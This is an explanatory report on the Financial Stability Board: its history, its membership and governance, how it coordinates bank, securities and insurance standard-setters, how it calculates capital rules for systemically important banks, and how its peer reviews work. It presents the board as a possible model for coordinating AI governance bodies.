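# The Financial Stability Board as a coordinator of specialised standard-setters, and as a model for AI

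## What the Financial Stability Board is and why it was created

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body in Basel, Switzerland, that coordinates the officials who oversee the world's banks, financial markets and insurers. The G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and (since 2023) the African Union, set it up in 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators and the international committees that write common rules for each part of finance. It looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, tries to make the committees' work fit together, and reports publicly on how far its members have kept their promises. It cannot pass laws or fine anyone, and it does not supervise banks.

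Artificial intelligence now has a similar range of separate bodies. Some test models, others write standards or assess risks, and none is responsible for coordinating the rest. In 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and others revived the idea of a board that would coordinate these bodies as the FSB coordinates financial rule-makers. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

### Why finance has separate rule-makers

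Banks, markets and insurers fail their customers in different ways, and governments created a different kind of regulator for each. Bank supervisors are public agencies that license banks, inspect their books and can order changes. Because a bank takes deposits that people can withdraw any day and lends the money out for years, its supervisor focuses mainly on whether it can absorb losses. Securities regulators, who oversee trading in shares and bonds, focus more on honest disclosure and fair prices. Insurance supervisors focus on whether an insurer will still have the money when a policyholder claims, perhaps decades later.

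These agencies' powers stop at the border, and the firms' business does not. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed a Cologne bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, in the middle of its currency trades. Other banks had already paid it Deutsche marks and were still waiting for their dollars in New York. By the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had created what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. One of its first aims, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, was that no bank should escape supervision. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks, and it houses the committee.)

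In April 1983, eleven securities regulators from North and South America met in Quito and turned their regional association into a worldwide one, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), according to the Polish financial supervisor KNF's *International organizations* page. IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions (countries, or territories such as Hong Kong that run their own financial rules), according to its *Fact Sheet* (2022). The insurance body, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), came last, in 1994. The IAIS puts its members' share of the world's insurance premiums at 97%.

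All three are standard-setting bodies, which are international committees of national regulators or experts that write common rules, called standards, for one sector. Countries then put these standards into their own law. The best-known standard is the Basel Committee's 1988 accord, which required a bank's capital to equal at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' own money, which takes losses before depositors do. The accord counted ordinary company loans at full value and home mortgages at half, so a bank with $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital, and a bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million.

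The accord was soft law rather than a treaty, meaning that its rules carried no legal obligation and took effect only when countries adopted them. The committee's members set themselves a deadline of the end of 1992. According to the BIS, virtually every country with active international banks eventually adopted the standard, including many with no seat on the committee.

### The Financial Stability Forum of 1999

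By the 1990s, dividing oversight by sector suited financial firms less and less well. The same group might own a bank, a securities dealer and an insurance company, and no particular supervisor was responsible for large hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools that often trade with borrowed money. A run on the Thai currency in July 1997 grew into a financial crisis across East Asia, and in September 1998 an American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, came so close to collapse that its Wall Street lenders had to rescue it.

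In October 1998 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, the seven leading industrial democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how the various supervisors and international institutions should work together. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) found that the sector bodies had raised standards a good deal. But each gathered information on its own segment, and none had enough to judge how risks were building up across the financial system.

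Tietmeyer was concerned about systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one firm or market spreads and disables the whole system. Herstatt is a small example, because the bank's own losses mattered less to the world than the sudden fear that any payment in transit might vanish. Tietmeyer listed several sources of such a shock, including a weak economy, the collapse of one big institution, and faults in the payment and settlement systems that connect institutions. The sector bodies dealt mostly with micro-prudential questions, meaning whether each individual firm is sound. But sound firms can still produce an unsound system, for instance if they all sell the same asset at the same time. No one was responsible for the macro-prudential question of whether the system as a whole is safe.

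Tietmeyer saw no need for "sweeping institutional changes" and instead proposed a regular meeting called the Financial Stability Forum. It would bring together three officials from each G7 country, the chairs of the standard-setting bodies, and representatives of institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in trouble. The Forum would meet about twice a year and have a small secretariat at the BIS. The G7 agreed within days, and the Forum first met in Washington in April 1999. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore were invited later that year.

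Lombardi (2011), in *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes what the Forum lacked. Its first job was to pick out 12 international standards that every country should adopt. Yet the emerging economies expected to do most of the adopting had no seat, and they had little voice in many of the bodies that wrote the standards. Their exclusion was deliberate, since a working group of rich and developing countries had proposed a very similar forum in October 1998 with "full inclusion" of the important emerging markets. Lombardi cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's explanation that the G7 kept the membership narrow in order to keep control of the standards. The same working group had wanted countries to review one another's rules voluntarily, and the G7 itself had mentioned peer review when it widened Tietmeyer's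 brief, but the Forum's mandate left it out.

### What fell between the bodies in 2008

Banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much debt and too little cash, problems that clearly fell within the Basel Committee's remit. Other failures were harder to assign to one body. The clearest example is American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers.

AIG sold credit default swaps through a unit outside its insurance companies. These work like insurance on a debt, in that the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The swaps AIG sold to banks covered, among other things, securities that bundled American home loans. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as a guarantee if those securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened in 2008, and AIG could not raise all the cash it owed. On 16 September,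 the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

American insurance supervisors had been watching the insurance companies, which did not hold the swaps on their books. Bank supervisors had been watching the buyers, many of whom used AIG's promise to justify holding less capital. The same gap existed internationally between the IAIS and the Basel Committee. Lombardi names several markets that no regulator was exclusively responsible for: shadow banking (lending by firms that are not banks), securities lending, and over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that two parties strike privately instead of on an exchange, including credit default swaps). Securities regulators might have taken an interest in these derivatives, but they were at first reluctant to see financial stability as their job because they put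 investor protection and orderly pricing first.

In 1999 Tietmeyer had warned of shocks from large insurance companies and from firms that nobody supervised, and the Forum had nine years to act on the warning. Its members also included most of the relevant authorities, because AIG was American and the banks that bought its swaps were largely American and European. The Forum's narrow membership, which governments criticised most strongly afterwards, therefore does little to explain the AIG failure. A more likely explanation is that the Forum could notice a gap between two rule-makers but had no settled way of getting anyone to fill it. The Forum did react quickly once the trouble started. A working group under Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, produced an early diagnosis that drew on all the sector bodies, and the heads of those bodies, who sat in the group, took its conclusions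 back to their own organisations.

### London in April, Pittsburgh in September

At their first summit, in Washington in November 2008, the G20's leaders backed the Financial Stability Forum as coordinator of the regulatory response, on condition that it "expand urgently to a broader membership of emerging economies". At their second, in London on 2 April 2009, the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) re-established the Forum as the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate and a promise of more capacity.

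Eleven G20 countries that had not belonged to the board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, joined the new board, including China, India and Brazil. Spain and the European Commission joined too. This doubled the number of member countries and territories from 12 to 24. Members also took on obligations that the Forum had never imposed, such as implementing international standards and undergoing periodic peer review, according to the notice issued the day the board was established (FSB, 2009). The standard-setting bodies were to report to the board on their work while keeping their independence. The board would also run regular early-warning exercises with the IMF and support supervisory colleges, which are standing groups of supervisors who share responsibility for one large cross-border firm.

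The London declaration also addressed the kind of problem AIG had posed, though it did not name the company. The leaders promised to extend oversight to shadow banks, hedge funds and credit derivatives. They asked the IMF and the FSB for guidelines on identifying firms and markets that could endanger the financial system, and wanted the guidelines to be based on "what institutions do rather than their legal form". Under that test, an insurer's swaps unit counts as a dealer in credit risk, whatever licence its parent company holds.

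Histories of the FSB date its founding to either April or September 2009 because it began work before it had a charter. The G20 leaders endorsed the Charter at their Pittsburgh summit on 25 September 2009. FSB (2009) describes the endorsement as the body's formal establishment, but notes that work had started straight after the G20's London summit in April. The FSB's own history page uses the April date.

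### The body today

The FSB's members are authorities, not countries. The United States, for example, is represented by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and China by its finance ministry, its central bank and its National Financial Regulatory Administration. No American insurance supervisor has a seat. The annex to the Articles of Association, last amended in June 2025 (FSB, 2025), lists authorities from 24 countries and territories and from the European Union, which is why some accounts give 24 members and others 25. South Africa is the only African country on the list. Russia is still listed, but its authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now.

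Ten international bodies are also members. Four are financial institutions: the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy forum of mostly rich countries. The other six include the Basel Committee, IOSCO, the IAIS and the board that writes international accounting standards.

All FSB members meet in the Plenary, its only decision-making body. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page, the Plenary has 59 representatives from the national and European authorities, six from the financial institutions and eight from the standard-setters and central bank committees. A country's seats depend on the size of its economy and financial markets. When Lombardi wrote in 2011, countries such as Argentina and Singapore had one seat each, and the largest economies had three. The Plenary decides by consensus,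 so extra seats let a country bring more people to the discussion but don't give it more votes. In practice, a proposal passes if nobody objects after a proper chance to do so. A smaller Steering Committee runs the agenda between meetings, and Lombardi thought that real influence had moved there as the membership grew.

Officials from about 70 other jurisdictions take part through six regional groups, which cover the Americas, Asia, the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa. They can comment on proposals and discuss risks with each other, but the Plenary makes the decisions.

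Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB while serving as governor of the Bank of England. The chair's term is three years, renewable once. John Schindler, the secretary general, runs a secretariat of 40 people in Basel, most of them on loan from member authorities. That is about double the 19 whom Lombardi counted in 2011, when the IMF department that dealt with financial stability employed a few hundred. Lombardi worried that officials on loan would take their knowledge with them when they left, and that so small a staff would have to rely on analysis from the biggest members, who could then steer the agenda. The first worry still seems to apply, since most of the staff are on loan.

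The FSB gets most of its money from the BIS, which hosts it under a renewable five-year agreement. In 2012 the members considered a membership fee and decided against it. The Articles now also allow voluntary contributions from members.

### A charter without legal force

Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, called the new board a "fourth pillar" of global economic governance, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Those three institutions are based on treaties, whereas the FSB is based on the *Financial Stability Board Charter* of 2009. The last substantive article states that the Charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

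The board did not legally exist in its first years, which is one reason it relied entirely on borrowed staff. At Cannes in November 2011, G20 leaders asked for a more lasting arrangement. The FSB (2012) replied that a treaty organisation was not appropriate "at this juncture" and recommended an association under Swiss law, the form that FIFA and the International Olympic Committee also use. G20 leaders endorsed the amended Charter in June 2012, and the FSB became an association on 28 January 2013. As an association, the FSB can make contracts in its own name, such as the one with the BIS.

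The members said they chose this light form to keep the body flexible and member-driven. There was probably a practical reason too, because a treaty would have needed approval in some two dozen countries, and many of the people involved were central bankers and regulators with no power to sign one. Lombardi thought that a board whose resolutions bind nobody has trouble holding its members to account, and that legal status might push it towards clearer rules.

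The FSB's decisions remained non-binding after its legal form changed. The 2012 Charter repeats the sentence about rights and obligations word for word. Article 10 of the FSB Articles adds that the FSB's policy decisions "shall not be binding", and lets a member stand aside from any decision that conflicts with its own legal or policy framework. Any member can leave at any time.

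## How the board divides work among the standard-setters

The FSB's decisions are not binding, so they carry weight only if the people who must apply them have already agreed to them. Much of the FSB's procedure is designed to get that agreement in stages, starting with a few specialists and ending with ministers. During this process, members also decide whether the board or one of the sector bodies will write each rule.

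### From a first worry to national law

The FSB starts work on a problem when G20 leaders or finance ministers ask it to, or when its own members raise a danger. At Pittsburgh in 2009, for example, G20 leaders asked for proposals on banks that had become too big to fail. Members usually raise dangers through the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, a group of senior officials who look for weak points in the financial system.

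The Plenary fits both kinds of request into an annual work programme. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), the members recently discussed the growing use of borrowed money in government bond markets and possible weaknesses among insurers. For 2027 they gave priority to AI, stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency), non-bank finance and cross-border payments. The heads of the standard-setting bodies are supposed to compare plans with the FSB in regular calls, so that two bodies don't unknowingly start on the same subject.

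A working group then takes up the subject. In its *Procedural Guidelines*, the FSB (2021) asks for written terms of reference for every group that state why the subject matters for financial stability, which committee the group answers to, which standard-setters it must consult and when it will disband. A group that overruns must ask the Plenary for more time. If the subject lies within one sector, it makes sense to leave the rule to that sector's standard-setter, which drafts it under its own procedures. If the subject crosses sectors, the FSB can draft the text itself with help from the sector bodies.

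Members of a working group normally get at least five weekdays to comment on a first draft and three on a final one. They then have two more for a "fatal-flaw" review, meant only for objections serious enough to stop the text. Members can normally see one another's comments and who made them, and the secretariat takes silence to mean that a member has no comments. An authority that dislikes a draft must therefore object early and in front of its peers, which probably makes late opposition in the Plenary less common.

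The Plenary may also put the draft out for public comment, normally for 60 days. The FSB publishes each reply unless the respondent asks it not to, and when it issues the final text it also publishes a report explaining how it dealt with the replies. The members' discussions stay confidential. A member who loses an argument in the Plenary can have its view recorded in the meeting summary, but the FSB does not publish the summaries, so outsiders seldom learn who resisted a rule or what won their agreement.

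The guidelines ask the Plenary to discuss papers for the G20 at least a week before the G20 meets. The chair then reports to the ministers, most recently in Bailey's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), written before their October meeting in Bangkok. A G20 endorsement adds no legal force, but it puts politicians' names to a promise that their own parliaments and regulators must carry out.

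Many proposals slow down at that last step. The FSB acknowledged in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) that progress on the G20's plan for faster and cheaper cross-border payments now depends on individual countries. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led a review in 2026 of whether the way the board makes rules hinders their adoption. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on Reuters, the reviewers mainly blamed differences between countries' laws, markets and capacity to act. But they also found that the FSB had sometimes taken too little account of those differences and had made its recommendations needlessly hard to adopt. They advised it to start with broad principles when a risk is new and add detail as understanding improves.

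### Seats and committees

Under Article 11 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), a country's number of Plenary seats depends on how it organises oversight as well as on the size of its economy and markets. In the FSB's current list of members, ten countries have three seats each: Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Twelve have two each, and Hong Kong and Singapore have one each. The EU has three, two of them for the European Central Bank (ECB). Argentina had a single seat when Lombardi wrote, but gained a second in 2014, as did Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

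The members negotiate carefully over these places, although nobody votes. A country with two or three seats has to put one of its officials in the back row, with the same right to speak. When the ECB received a second seat in 2016 for its new bank supervision arm, France, Germany and Italy agreed to take turns giving up a place at the table. Between them they always have five places at the table and four behind it. A third seat is useful mainly because it lets a country bring its finance ministry, its central bank and a regulator, which may well disagree with one another. The Netherlands sends its central bank and finance ministry, but its securities regulator has no seat.

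The standard-setting bodies have seats too, and their chairs often hold national office as well. Toshiyuki Miyoshi appears twice on the list, once for Japan's financial regulator and once as chair of the IAIS's executive committee. Fabio Panetta appears both as governor of the Bank of Italy and as chair of the committee that writes rules for payment systems. Erik Thedéen, who chairs the Basel Committee, runs Sweden's central bank, and Jean-Paul Servais, who chairs IOSCO's board, heads a Belgian regulator, though neither country is a member of the FSB. Much of the coordination must happen because the same few people attend several of these meetings.

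The Plenary has to meet only twice a year. Between its meetings, the Steering Committee guides the work, commissions papers, sets up working groups and prepares options for the Plenary to choose from. The committee meets at least four times a year, and its members need the chair's approval to send a stand-in. The Plenary decides who sits on the committee, but only the chair can propose names. These rules help explain why Lombardi thought influence had moved to the committee, which can shape the Plenary's decisions by preparing the options.

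The FSB has four standing committees. The vulnerabilities committee looks for dangers, and the committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation handles the policy response, including questions that fall between two sectors. A third tracks whether countries adopt the standards, and the fourth handles the budget. The leaders of the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the IAIS sit on both of the first two, according to the FSB's pages *Members of Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities* and *Members of Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation*. The sector bodies are therefore present both when the FSB identifies a problem and when it decides who should deal with it.

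### What the Charter provides for the standard-setters

Article 2(1)(e) of the Charter gives the FSB the task of undertaking "joint strategic reviews" of the standard-setting bodies' policy work, to make sure that it is timely, coordinated, aimed at the right priorities and free of gaps. The Steering Committee conducts these reviews together with the bodies under review. Article 2(2) adds the job of dealing with overlaps and clarifying who is responsible for what as national systems change. The bodies report to the FSB on their work, but Article 6(3) preserves their independence and their existing reporting lines. The Charter does not let the FSB amend, delay or veto a Basel Committee standard.

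Article 2(3) gives the board its strongest power. Where a gap in the rules threatens financial stability, the FSB may develop standards itself, in collaboration with the sector bodies, if the subject falls outside every other body's field or cuts across several of them. The old Financial Stability Forum had no settled way of filling such gaps. The article also protects the sector bodies, since the FSB may not write a rival rule on bank capital, for example, simply because it dislikes the Basel Committee's version.

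This division shows in the Compendium of Standards, the FSB's public list of the financial standards that its members regard as important for a sound system. The FSB wrote very few of them. Each entry names the body that issued it, and only that body can change it. A shorter list of key standards grew out of the twelve that the Forum picked. It includes the Basel Committee's principles for supervising banks, IOSCO's for securities markets and the IAIS's for insurers, as well as standards from bodies that have no seat on the FSB, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A small country's finance ministry with limited staff can use the shorter list to decide what to adopt first, and the IMF and the World Bank use the same standards when they examine a country's financial system.

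### Ending "too big to fail"

The rules for very large banks are the best example of this division of work, because the FSB and the Basel Committee each had to write parts of them. When a government is bound to rescue a bank, people lend to it at low interest rates and pay little attention to what it does with the money. The bank can then take larger risks at the public's expense, which economists call moral hazard. Regulators can make such a bank less likely to fail by requiring more capital, and can make its failure less destructive by preparing to wind it up without a rescue. The Basel Committee did most of the work on capital, and the FSB did most of the work on winding banks up.

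In November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the board published a set of measures for these banks, together with its first list of them. The Basel Committee had written the scoring method, which compares a large bank with a worldwide sample of its peers using 13 indicators in five categories. The Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经) lists the categories in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) as size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border business. Substitutability covers how hard it would be for customers to find another bank to provide the same services, such as processing payments or holding securities for investors.

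For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for the sample and multiplies by 10,000. Each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the final score. A bank with 4% of the sample's total in size, 3% in interconnectedness, 2% in both substitutability and complexity, and 1.5% in cross-border business would have category scores of 400, 300, 200, 200 and 150, which average 250. A score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and each further 100 points moves it up one group, or "bucket". A score of 250 falls in the second bucket, which runs from 230 to 329. Scores are shares of a total, so a bank's score can rise simply because its competitors have shrunk. Anyone can check the scores, because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators alongside the FSB's list.

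Each bucket carries a surcharge, which is extra capital that banks must hold as common equity (shareholders' money). The FSB publishes the list every November after consulting the Basel Committee and national authorities. The latest, of 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full list. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, with a surcharge of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China are in the third, at 2%. Seven banks face 1.5% and sixteen face 1%. The fifth bucket, at 3.5%, is deliberately kept empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

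Only two banks changed buckets on the FSB's list in 2026. BNP Paribas rose from the second bucket to the third, and the Japanese group MUFG fell from the second to the first. BNP Paribas's obligation comes from the French supervisor, not from the list itself. The supervisor notified the bank that it must hold a 2% buffer from 1 January 2028, as Boursorama reported in *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR*. France also sets a separate buffer for banks that matter to its own economy, and only the higher of the two applies. That domestic buffer will be 1.75% in 2027, above the 1.5% that follows from the bank's old place on the FSB's list, so the domestic buffer will apply that year. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks on the list, as Gandel (2026) noted in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

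The FSB's own contribution in 2011 was a standard, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. Resolution means restructuring or winding up a failing firm while its essential services keep running. Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank, because depositors cannot wait years for a court to decide who gets what. Under the standard, each country should give a public authority the power to take control of a failing bank, sell parts of it, and briefly stop its trading partners from cancelling their contracts. The authority should also be able to cancel the bank's debts or turn them into shares, a step called bail-in. Lenders then become the new owners and bear losses that taxpayers would otherwise have covered. Each listed bank also needs a resolution plan and a standing group of officials from the countries where it operates.

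No sector body could easily have written this text. Winding up a bank involves finance ministries, central banks, deposit insurers and courts as well as the supervisors on the Basel Committee, and many of the same powers are useful when an insurer or securities dealer fails. The subject therefore fits both conditions in Article 2(3) fairly well.

Bail-in works only if the bank owes enough money to people who can afford to lose it. A bank funded almost entirely by deposits would have little else to convert into shares. In 2013 the G20's leaders asked the FSB for proposals, and in November 2015, after a public consultation, the board issued its rule on total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which is a bank's capital plus the long-term debt that an authority can cancel or convert. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and has been 18% since 2022, with later deadlines for banks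 based in emerging economies. The rule created the risk that banks would buy one another's loss-absorbing debt, so that one failure would damage the rest. The Basel Committee addressed this in October 2016 with a standard on how such holdings affect a bank's own capital, listed in the FSB's *Elenco G SIBs 2025* (2025).

The requirements add up as follows for an imaginary bank in the third bucket with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, excluding any extra buffers its own country may impose.

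| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount | Who wrote the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | 8% | $80 billion | Basel Committee |
| Buffer that applies to all banks | 2.5% | $25 billion | Basel Committee |
| Surcharge for the third bucket | 2% | $20 billion | Basel Committee (method), FSB (list) |
| Further loss-absorbing capacity, up to the 18% minimum | 10% | $100 billion | FSB |
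| Total | 22.5% | $225 billion | |

The 18% minimum comes to $180 billion. The bank's $80 billion of minimum capital counts towards it, and the bank must raise the other $100 billion, typically by selling long-term bonds. The two buffers do not count towards the 18%, so the bank must hold another $45 billion for them, which brings the total to $225 billion. At least $90 billion of that must be common equity, to cover 4.5 points of the 8% minimum and both buffers.

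A bank of the same size that was not on the list would need only $105 billion. Being listed adds $120 billion, of which $20 billion must come from shareholders and the rest can be debt. Moving from the second bucket to the third accounts for only $5 billion of the increase. The FSB's 2015 rule accounts for most of it, though banks can meet that rule more cheaply with bonds than with shares.

The 2015 rule also requires the bank's loss-absorbing capacity to equal at least 6.75% of its total exposures, roughly everything it has lent or promised, regardless of risk weights. For the imaginary bank, this second minimum becomes the stricter one once total exposures pass about $2.67 trillion, which could happen if it held many government bonds with low risk weights. The hardest test of these rules so far came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse collapsed while on the list.

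### Insurers and asset managers

The G20 had wanted the same treatment for any financial firm whose failure could endanger the system, and the FSB tried to extend it to two other sectors. In both, the FSB gave way and accepted the approach that the sector's standard-setter preferred.

In July 2013 the board published a list of nine insurers, including AIG, using a method written by the IAIS. The IAIS then designed a capital surcharge for them, as the Basel Committee had done for banks. But the insurance supervisors came to doubt this approach. Policyholders cannot usually withdraw their money overnight, so an insurer is much less likely than a bank to fail in a sudden run. A list also treats the ninth and tenth insurers very differently, although the two may be almost identical. And insurers can endanger the system without any one of them failing, for instance if dozens sell the same bonds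 in the same week. The IAIS, a sector body, was now making nearly the same point as Tietmeyer, that sound firms can produce an unsound system.

The list was losing support in the United States as well. In 2016 a federal court struck down the American authorities' decision to designate the insurer MetLife as systemically important. By late 2018 those authorities had also lifted the same designation from AIG and Prudential Financial, the other two American firms on the FSB's list. In November 2019 the IAIS adopted its Holistic Framework, under which supervisors monitor risks across the whole sector and can apply stricter measures to any insurer that needs them. The FSB suspended its list and then ended it in December 2022, and the surcharge never took effect.

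The FSB kept responsibility for the part of the policy on insurers that it had written itself. It reserved the right to state publicly that a particular insurer is systemically important, and it publishes a separate list of insurers that must have resolution plans. The notices collected with the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) show it updating that list, proposing guidance on which insurers should be on it, and reaffirming its use of the IAIS's framework. The division of labour for insurers is much like the one for banks, except that the IAIS decided against the surcharge.

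The FSB never produced a list of systemically important asset managers, the firms that invest money on behalf of pension funds and savers. It worked on a method jointly with IOSCO and published two drafts, in January 2014 and March 2015. The second draft included a possible threshold of $1 trillion in client money, which would have covered BlackRock, Vanguard and a few others. The firms replied that the money belonged to their clients. Clients bear the loss if an investment falls in value, and they can move their accounts elsewhere if the manager goes out of business. A capital surcharge designed for banks made little sense for companies that do not lend out their customers' money.

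Many funds promise investors their money back on any day while holding assets that take weeks to sell. If enough investors leave at once, the fund must sell in a hurry and prices fall for everybody. This danger comes from how a fund operates and can arise in a small firm as easily as in a giant one, so it strengthened the case for regulating activities rather than listing individual firms. In June 2015 IOSCO's board said that a review of activities should come first. The following month the FSB put its method for drawing up such a list on hold, and it has not revived it. In January 2017 it instead published 14 recommendations on fund managers' activities and left IOSCO to work out several of them in detail. IOSCO has since created a Financial Stability Engagement Group, whose two co-chairs now sit on both the FSB's vulnerabilities committee and its regulatory cooperation committee.

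The merits of these two cases are hard to separate from the lobbying, partly because Plenary discussions are confidential. The sector bodies had serious arguments, and the companies had strong reasons to support them. It is clearer that the FSB's list of banks rests on a method the bank supervisors believed in. The FSB has not imposed a list on a sector whose own standard-setter opposed one, and it is hard to see how it could, since the Plenary decides by consensus and the standard-setters' chairs take part.

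### Gadinis on finance ministries and elected politicians

In a 2013 article in the *Texas International Law Journal*, the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argued that before the crisis, independent agencies such as central banks and bank supervisors wrote the international rules at some distance from elected governments. The FSB changed this by admitting finance ministries as full members. Ministers answer to voters, or to a leader who does, so the change gave politicians a direct part in work that technicians had largely kept to themselves. It also made politicians more clearly responsible for the result. *The Financial Stability Board* (2013), an essay on a Harvard law journal's site, likewise describes the board as a link between the technocrats of the Basel Committee and the politicians who head finance ministries.

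The membership partly supports this. Finance ministries hold 21 of the 59 national and European seats, and every member country except South Korea and Singapore has its finance ministry on the board. But central banks and regulators outnumber them. All five FSB chairs, from Mario Draghi to Andrew Bailey, held senior posts at central banks when they took the job.

Politicians set the agenda on large banks. G20 leaders asked for the policy in 2009, asked for the loss-absorbing rule in 2013 and endorsed both, and supervisors alone probably could not have got bail-in laws through so many parliaments. The Basel Committee, which has no finance ministries among its members, chose the 13 indicators and the size of the surcharges. National bargaining is most visible in the 2015 rule, which gave banks from emerging economies, in practice the Chinese ones, until 2025 to reach 16% and until 2028 to reach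 18%. Finance ministries were not necessarily behind that concession, because a central bank may defend its country's banks just as stubbornly.

The other two cases fit Gadinis's argument less well, though neither had run its course when Gadinis made it in 2013. If finance ministries had taken charge, one might expect them to have pressed on with lists that the G20 had asked for. Politicians did intervene over asset managers, but the most visible were members of the US Congress, who attacked the FSB's plans from outside. On insurers, the US Treasury came out in 2017 in favour of regulating activities, but the IAIS was heading the same way, so the episode can't show which had more influence. Gadinis seems right that the FSB gave elected governments a say in which problems regulators take up. There is much less evidence that ministers decide what the rules contain, and their interest probably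 declines as a crisis recedes.

The annual list of banks may limit political conflict. Kranke (2019), which compares the FSB and the IMF, argues that measuring systemic risk has made it less politically contentious. A decision to make JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital than Wells Fargo would cause a serious dispute if ministers made it anew every November. Instead, it follows from a formula that ministers endorsed in 2011, and the 2026 list received little more than a few paragraphs in the financial press.

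## How peer review and public reporting press countries to comply

No international court can make a country adopt the rules that the FSB and the standard-setters write, but countries often adopt them without pressure. The officials who adopt a rule at home are frequently the ones who negotiated it in Basel, and they wanted it because it protects their own banks' customers. A small country may also find it cheaper to copy a tested standard than to write its own.

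Countries are more reluctant to comply when a rule is costly and others might avoid the cost. Suppose a bank's shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and its depositors accept 3%. Raising the capital requirement on $100 million of loans from 8% to 10.5% replaces $2.5 million of deposits with shareholders' money and costs the bank about $175,000 more a year. A rival from a country that still uses the old rule can lend a little more cheaply, and if that rival fails, some of the damage will fall on countries that kept their promise. Each country may therefore accept the stricter rule only if it can see that the others are applying it. One use of public reporting is to let countries check this.

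A country that falls short may also face disapproval from fellow regulators, doubts among investors, or obstacles for its banks in foreign markets. In 2009 it was unclear whether the new board could apply any of these pressures. Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*, counted monitoring and encouraging compliance among the board's serious challenges.

### What members promise

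In Article 6 of the FSB Charter, member countries promise to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, apply international standards, accept peer review, and take part in monitoring. The Charter sets no penalty for breaking these promises.

According to the FSB's *Leading by example* page, members commit to undergo the Financial Sector Assessment Program every five years, in which teams from the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's financial system and the authorities that oversee it. Members also promise to disclose how far they follow international standards, notably by publishing the detailed assessments, which rate a country's rules principle by principle. The FSB tries to schedule its own peer reviews between the IMF and World Bank assessments.

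The FSB (2010) called its aim a "race to the top", in which encouragement from peers leads countries to raise their standards. Members were to be examined first, partly because they could hardly ask non-members to accept an examination they had avoided themselves.

### A peer review from start to finish

The FSB (2017) sets out the procedure in a handbook for its reviewers. The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation chooses the subjects. A country review examines one member, normally on one or two topics, such as how it has followed up the IMF's recommendations. A thematic review examines one topic across the whole membership. Each year, the FSB expects to carry out about three country reviews, enough to cover every member in eight years, and one or two thematic reviews. If a topic lies wholly within one sector and that sector's standard-setter has a comparable review procedure, the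 standard-setter does the review instead.

Each review starts with terms of reference, which describe its aims, scope and timetable. For a country review, the secretariat drafts them in consultation with the country and IMF staff, and the committee approves them. The country can therefore influence which of its weaknesses the reviewers look at.

The committee's chair then picks a team from experts whom members have volunteered. A country review typically needs three to five people and a thematic review seven or eight, under a leader of Plenary rank. Each expert gives five to eight weeks of full-time-equivalent work, and the expert's home authority pays, so the arrangement costs the FSB little. Most reviewers work for an authority that will face a review of its own, which gives them a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be lenient.

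The authorities under review have two months to answer a questionnaire, and the review team may ask for copies of laws and supervisory guidance. The team compares the answers with assessments by other international bodies, and in a country review it also visits the country briefly. For a thematic review, all members answer the same questions, and the FSB invites public comments.

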